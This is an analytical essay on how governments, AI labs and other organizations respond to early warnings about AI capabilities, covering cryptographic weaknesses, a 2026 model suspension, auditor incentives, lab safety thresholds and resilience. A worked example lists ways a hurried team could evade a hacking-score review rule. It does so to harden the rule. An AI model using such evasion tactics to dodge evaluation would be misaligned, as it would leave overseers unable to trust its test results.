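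Outsiders cannot yet tell how long the government took to respond to the warning. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates. If they told the government in November, it acted quickly, but if they told it in August, officials spent months deciding how to respond, though they may have used some of that time to check the mathematics. Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can have a reason to keep a flaw secret. Only people with access to classified information could confirm whether it knew.

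### Prepared for a different threat

Governments had spent more than ten years preparing for quantum computers. The weaknesses came from AI instead, but the preparation was still useful.

The NSA published guidance in 2015 on the need to prepare for quantum computing risks (Inside Quantum Technology, *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*). In September 2022, it announced which post-quantum algorithms the most sensitive US systems would have to use, with a target of 2035 (NSA, 2022; Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). Officials started before anyone knew when, or whether, a quantum computer able to break codes would exist, because new cryptography takes so long to deploy. The NSA has estimated that full deployment on these systems can take 20 years or more (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security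 Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*).

The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the cryptography, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. An organization is already too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

because an attacker can record encrypted data now and read it later. If records must stay secret for 10 years and replacement takes 20, the work has to begin 30 years before the codes break. An official using this rule needs only a rough guess at *z*, and doesn't need to know what will break the codes. Work that began in 2015 helps against a quantum computer and against an AI-discovered shortcut, as long as the new codes resist both.

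The main post-quantum standards have held up so far. NIST (2026) said after the November 30 research that it remained confident in them, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their private findings don't affect them. An organization that had finished switching to these standards would have had much less to do in December. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. He also rejected the excuse that quantum computers "may never turn up".

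But governments were also lucky. HAWK was a post-quantum design too, and the November 30 research targeted the mathematics of two finished standards. Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. If AI had found a practical attack there first, governments would have spent ten years moving towards the weaker codes. Preparing for the wrong threat worked because both threats happened to have the same remedy. Otto quotes a security executive who recommends "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organization uses each kind of cryptography and being able to replace it. This approach depends less on luck because it would help whichever code fails next.

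A standard also has to be put into use. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 to speed up the switch, and Otto reports that it moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Yet in November, Williams (2026), in *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem*, reported that defense agencies were starting the work by spreading awareness. The British figure is encouraging, but it measures traffic, much of which probably comes from modern browsers and large websites that update automatically. The remaining 30% may include old equipment that is hard to update. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

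The cryptography case is a partial success. Officials acted on a distant, uncertain warning early enough to have something ready, even though Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest that few voters would have rewarded them for it. They did much less well on the final step, where thousands of organizations have to spend money on a threat they can't see.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government acted much faster against two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control order suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on June 30, after a national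 security review by the Commerce Department, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked the ban to cybersecurity concerns. On a favorable view, officials did what Betts's leaders so often failed to do. They received a warning and acted without waiting for an attack or for certainty. They used a legal power they already had, and they could reverse the decision, unlike a cyberattack. The rule for false alarms could support them as well. If an 18-day suspension cost $500 million and would have avoided a $50 billion disaster, even a 1% chance of that disaster would have just about justified it. (These figures are invented, and no official has published real ones.)

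The rule can also count against the order, because *L* includes only the harm that the suspension avoided. Users got both models back in July. Unless the review led to better safeguards or gave defenders time to repair something, the government had only delayed the danger by 18 days. The public record doesn't settle this, so the order could have been a justified response, a reaction to a false alarm, or an ineffective response to a real warning.

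The government seems to have improvised. It stepped in after the models had customers, though an earlier check would have disrupted fewer people. The order applied to foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, which suggests that its drafters hadn't worked out how a company would comply. Officials don't seem to have published in advance which abilities would lead to a suspension, or what Anthropic would have to show to end one.

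Some of the missing procedure was only then being created. A separate executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The outside auditors that six companies agreed in December to hire could also give officials earlier notice. An official defending the June order could fairly say that nobody had a procedure ready and that waiting for one would have repeated the usual mistake of acting late. That would excuse improvising once, but not again after the next warning, because the government will have had time to prepare.

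## Practices that could shorten the delay

An organization that expects another warning can prepare in several ways, each of which helps at a different point between seeing the evidence and acting on it. For instance, a colleague who disagrees can correct a misreading of the evidence but can't fund a response. Researchers have run good experiments on some of these practices, but hardly any inside AI companies.

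### Dissent from people who mean it

When everyone in a group interprets a result the same way, a common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues tested whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. Groups with a member who really held a minority view produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate the team tried. In related work, Nemeth's team found signs that people who heard an appointed critic mostly thought of further arguments for what they already believed.

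These were short laboratory experiments that measured ideas rather than correct decisions. An appointed critic may also be better than none. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that a devil's advocate's critique led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone.

A lab can find someone who sincerely thinks its plan is wrong and fund a small test of their view. In 2019, for example, DeepMind could have given someone who believed in language models a few weeks of computing time and a date to report back. An evaluator could ask the colleague most worried about a model to design a test and write down in advance which result would be reassuring.

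Dissent helps an organization interpret evidence, but it doesn't make anyone pay attention. In October 2002, the official US intelligence estimate included the State Department intelligence bureau's doubts that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The doubts were correct, but few members of Congress read the full document.

### Forecasts that somebody has to answer

Scored forecasts can help with attention if a named person has to respond to them. Staff give a probability for a precise question with a closing date, and the organization scores every answer afterwards. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. After a few dozen questions,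 managers can see whose judgment to trust.

There is fairly good evidence that organizations can improve their forecasts. In a tournament funded by US intelligence, less than an hour of training made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate, according to *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) by Welton Chang and colleagues. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied forecasting markets in which employees of Google, Ford and a third company traded on questions about their own firms. The markets' squared errors were up to 25% smaller than those of the companies' experts.

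An accurate forecast doesn't oblige anyone to act. One way to fix this is to require a written response by a deadline, as US law sometimes does. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days. Recipients of all kinds have adopted roughly four in five of the board's recommendations. That rate is encouraging, but the board may avoid recommending things it knows recipients will reject.

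Suppose a lab asks its staff how likely its next model is to solve more than 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Preparing would cost $2 million and would avoid $8 million of expected damage if the model passed 60%, so the lab should prepare once the probability is above 25%. The lab could then require its head of security to write down what will change, or why nothing will, within ten days of the median forecast passing 25%. Microsoft had no such deadline in 2018, and it reconsidered only after Scott compared its language models with Google's.

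The main weakness of forecasting is the choice of questions. Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores better than demand or risk, and an organization may ask about scores because they are easy to check. A forecast of harm can also look wrong afterwards if it leads people to prevent the harm. A government could ask a standing panel of forecasters the same questions every month and name the official who must respond when the median forecast moves by a set amount. The simplest use for an evaluator is to predict a model's score before running the test, since a large miss shows that the evaluator's understanding of the model is out of date.

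### Units with their own budget and customers

When managers understand a technology but see it as a threat to what they already sell, the problem is how they value it. A separate unit can earn its own revenue from the new technology without having to justify what the old business loses.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation for *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004). More than 90% succeeded when the company gave the new business its own staff and methods but had the same senior executives oversee both it and the existing business. Only a quarter succeeded inside the existing departments, and none succeeded with a cross-functional team or with a separate team that lacked support from the top. However, companies chose the structures themselves and may have given the best structure to the most promising projects. More persuasive evidence comes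 from eight projects that switched to this structure partway through, seven of which then did better.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers facing the internet explains why money alone isn't enough. He distinguished resource rigidity, a firm's failure to change what it spends money on, from routine rigidity, its failure to change how it works. Seeing the internet as a threat got newspapers to spend, but it also made them stick to familiar routines, so they paid for websites that closely resembled the printed paper. Gilbert found that a separate unit could treat the internet as an opportunity while the parent company kept funding it because it still saw the internet as a threat.

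A later study of German booksellers and European mobile phone companies only partly supports this, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. Fear of loss loosened budgets only when managers felt moderately in control. The prospect of gain could also loosen them, provided managers felt in control. But the study did support separate units, because their independence encouraged people to experiment.

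Google could have given LaMDA's developers a small internal company with its own brand and paying users. Two of them, De Freitas and Shazeer, created something similar after they left. A separate unit can still fail if the parent stops funding it or ignores what it learns. USA Today's online business had trouble getting help from the print newspaper until the newspaper's publisher tied executives' bonuses to the growth of the whole company.

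Gilbert's finding also applies to evaluators and governments, which may get more money after a scare and spend it on more of the tests they already run. Some of that money would be better spent on a small team with its own budget, whose only job is to build the tests that will replace the current ones.

### How Nokia's board got managers to talk

Nokia is the best-documented case of an organization repairing its upward reporting. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions during Strategy Making*, compare the years when Nokia clung to its Symbian software with 2012 and 2013, when a new chairman, Risto Siilasmaa, led the board. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* says the research is based on 120 interviews. (The paper itself counts 121.)

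Under the old board, executives gave polished presentations and got few open questions. One leading director kept a gavel in the boardroom and used it to control discussion. The new board changed several practices:

- **Rules for discussion.** Directors and executives agreed to debate passionately but respectfully, and to assume that others meant well. When somebody broke the rules, the chairman spoke to them privately. One director apologized to an executive in front of the whole board.
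- **A place for bad news.** Board presentations began to include a slide titled "What keeps me up at night", on which the chief executive listed his main worries.
- **Required alternatives.** The board kept asking for every option, including ones that tired executives wanted to drop. Nokia assigned teams to analyze them, and sometimes had two consulting firms study the same one.
- **Contact with possible partners.** Executives negotiated with other companies and even began building phones with some of them, which made the weaknesses of each plan harder to ignore.

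The required alternatives seem to have mattered most. Executives had considered phones the company's most valuable business until an investment bank showed two of them that the smartphone business was losing money and had a negative value. Nokia had spent years trying to get rid of its half of Nokia Siemens Networks, a maker of telecommunications equipment. When the chief financial officer suggested buying the other half instead, few people liked the idea, but the board had it analyzed along with the other alternatives. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for $7.2 billion and bought full ownership of the network company for $2.2 billion. Nokia's market value rose from about $6 billion in June 2012 to $25 billion in December 2013.

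The rise in value doesn't show that better conversations caused the recovery. Nokia also had a new chief executive, and by 2012 its losses were forcing a decision. Seventy-six of the interviews had already appeared in Vuori and Huy's earlier study of fear at Nokia, so the two studies are not independent. People who took part in a successful turnaround also have reason to praise how they did it. The board helped Nokia give up a failing plan, but it didn't help the company see the smartphone shift early, since the shift was already five years old.

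Still, the practices require few resources, and an AI lab could copy most of them. For example, its head of safety could show the board a page of unresolved worries, with the actual test scores, at every meeting. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might break its safety rules before deciding whether to make a formal report.

### Outside evaluators and who pays them

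Outsiders can produce evidence that a company would rather not look for, and can report it without fear for their jobs. That could help with the first step, getting the evidence, and the fifth, reporting it upward. But outside advice does little if the people who receive it are free to ignore it. Sometime between 2007 and 2009, Nokia's executives asked consultants what the iPhone meant for them and then, according to one informant, "shot the ideas down".

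*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

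The new American commitments look more like the system that failed in Gujarat. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to do. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could meet every date and still have no audit result when it releases its next model.

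Each company will hire its own auditor, so the auditor will have a reason to keep the company happy. A government could remove much of that reason by assigning auditors from an approved pool and charging companies a fixed fee. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person could measure a chimney's true emissions, because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tried.

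Anthropic has tried two other arrangements. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law requiring them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see models that the company uses internally but never releases, which tests done around a release miss. Their use is too new to have a track record, and it depends on employees feeling free to talk to them, which the dismissals at OpenAI may have made harder.

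### Thresholds written before the test

A written threshold addresses the last step, action, because the lab decides what it will do before anyone has a launch to defend. A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that people who made "if-then" plans of this kind were considerably more likely to reach their goals. But those people mostly wanted to carry out their plans, while a lab that reaches a threshold may badly want to avoid carrying out its plan.

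Anthropic has kept the most detailed public record of how such a policy changes:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first version commits Anthropic to pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place in time | Sets the rule |
| October 2024 | The interval between regular tests goes from three months to six | Looser |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop certain sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Looser |
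| February 2026 | The commitment to act regardless of competitors goes, and published risk reports and safety goals come in | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The trust gains its powers over outside review | Tighter |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard to a model.

The most important change came in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reasoning is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the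 careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

A company is most tempted to skip a safeguard when it faces competition, so a commitment that competition can cancel is weakest when it is most needed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

The policy has also become less specific. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Those were small lapses, but the company could tell it was late only because it had written down a deadline. The current policy says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so a lapse would be harder to prove.

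Even a numerical threshold can leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if AI progress runs at double its normal rate. In its example, a normal year brings improvements equivalent to nine times as much computing, so a year at double the rate brings two years' worth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. But the threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the speedup, and people at the company will have to decide whether it did.

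OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more encouraging in some ways. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards before release. The company had noticed the shift, published it and accepted new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead.

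*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while Astra approached the threshold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July, though the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). New evidence can be a good reason to rewrite a rule, but when a company does so just before the rule applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the rule or evading it.

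Companies can also pause voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. This is real restraint, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

### A rule for a jump in a hacking score

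Suppose a lab tests every model on 100 private hacking tasks. The last model to get a full security review solved 34 of them, and a new one solves 58. The lab had already adopted this rule:

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The new model solves at least 15 more tasks than the last fully reviewed model, with ten attempts at each task and a fixed set of tools |
| Owner | Dana Ruiz, head of security evaluation, or her deputy if she is away |
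| Deadline | A signed decision within ten working days, with an outside evaluator's opinion attached |
| Default action | Only the review team may use the model, and this continues until there is a signed decision |

The new model is 24 tasks ahead, so the rule applies. The model is held back automatically, and anyone who wants to release it has to persuade Ruiz. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that a lab should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

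The 15-task margin keeps false alarms rare. If two equally good models each solved about 40% of such tasks, the new one would finish 15 or more tasks ahead by luck only about 2% of the time. The lab would lose two weeks to a false alarm, which is acceptable if the alternative is releasing a model that can break into hospitals.

Comparing each model with the last one reviewed, rather than the last one built, guards against the gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA. Suppose a gain of 15 tasks triggers a review, and scores rise from 34 to 42 to 50. The third model is only 8 tasks ahead of the second, but it would trigger a review because it is 16 ahead of the first, which was the last one reviewed.

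A team in a hurry could still get around the rule:

- It could try less hard. If a model solves each task in 10% of its attempts, it will solve about 65 of the 100 tasks in ten attempts each, but only about 10 in one attempt each. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts and the tools.
- It could test late. The deadline runs from the day of the score, so the lab could let its engineers use the model for months before testing it. The rule should require the test before anyone uses the model for ordinary work.
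- It could throw out tasks. Reviewers might decide that the new model had seen ten of its solved tasks in training, which would cut its score to 48 and the gap to 14. They should remove the same ten tasks from the old model's score too. If the old model had solved four of them, its score falls to 30 and the gap is 18, so the review goes ahead.
- It could change the rule or the owner. Any change should apply only to models whose training has not begun, and the board should approve a new owner.

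The rule also stops working once a reviewed model solves 86 tasks, because no later model can be 15 ahead. The lab should have a harder set ready well before then, perhaps when a model first solves 70.

Ruiz could also sign whatever her superiors want. It would help if her pay didn't depend on launches and if the outside evaluator sent the raw score straight to the board. The chief executive could still overrule her. A voluntary rule can't prevent that, but it can require the chief executive to put the decision in writing and send it to the board. A government could make the default legally binding, so that a company would need permission to lift it. The government would then have to review the evidence quickly, or every false alarm would become a long and expensive ban.

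### Resilience instead of early warning

These practices all try to make organizations notice and act sooner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. A resilient society can limit the harm from a dangerous capability and recover from it, even if no one saw it coming. The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

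Their main reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a threshold at one lab can only delay a danger, because someone else will release a similar model. They also think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI itself, which would leave some time to prepare.

General defenses, which work whether or not anyone notices a capability shift, can prevent as much harm as early detection. Suppose a piece of evidence must get through six independent steps between its first appearance and a decision, with an 85% chance at each. It gets through all six only 38% of the time. If the response then prevents 80% of the harm, early detection prevents about 30% on average, the same as a general defense that always prevents 30%. Raising one of the six steps from 85% to 95% increases the harm prevented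 by early detection to only 34%. Using both defenses prevents about 51%, if each removes its share of the harm the other leaves.

Resilience can replace early detection when a defense works against many threats, is in place before they arrive, and protects against damage that people can repair. Hospitals with offline copies of their records can recover from an attack no matter who or what wrote the malware. In December, post-quantum cryptography came close to replacing early detection for organizations that had already switched to it.

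General preparation can't replace detection when the damage is permanent or the defense has to fit the threat. Better ventilation and stocks of masks would slow many engineered viruses, but a vaccine has to match the virus, and people would die while scientists developed it. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies are public. In those cases a few weeks' notice could be very valuable, even if it came with many false alarms.

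Kapoor and colleagues plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning if AI starts automating its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

Like other kinds of preparation, resilience costs money before voters can see a benefit. A government that ignores a specific warning about one power grid may be no more likely to pay for backup power everywhere. It may then be more practical to build resilience into spending that happens anyway, for example by requiring offline backups whenever a hospital replaces its computers.
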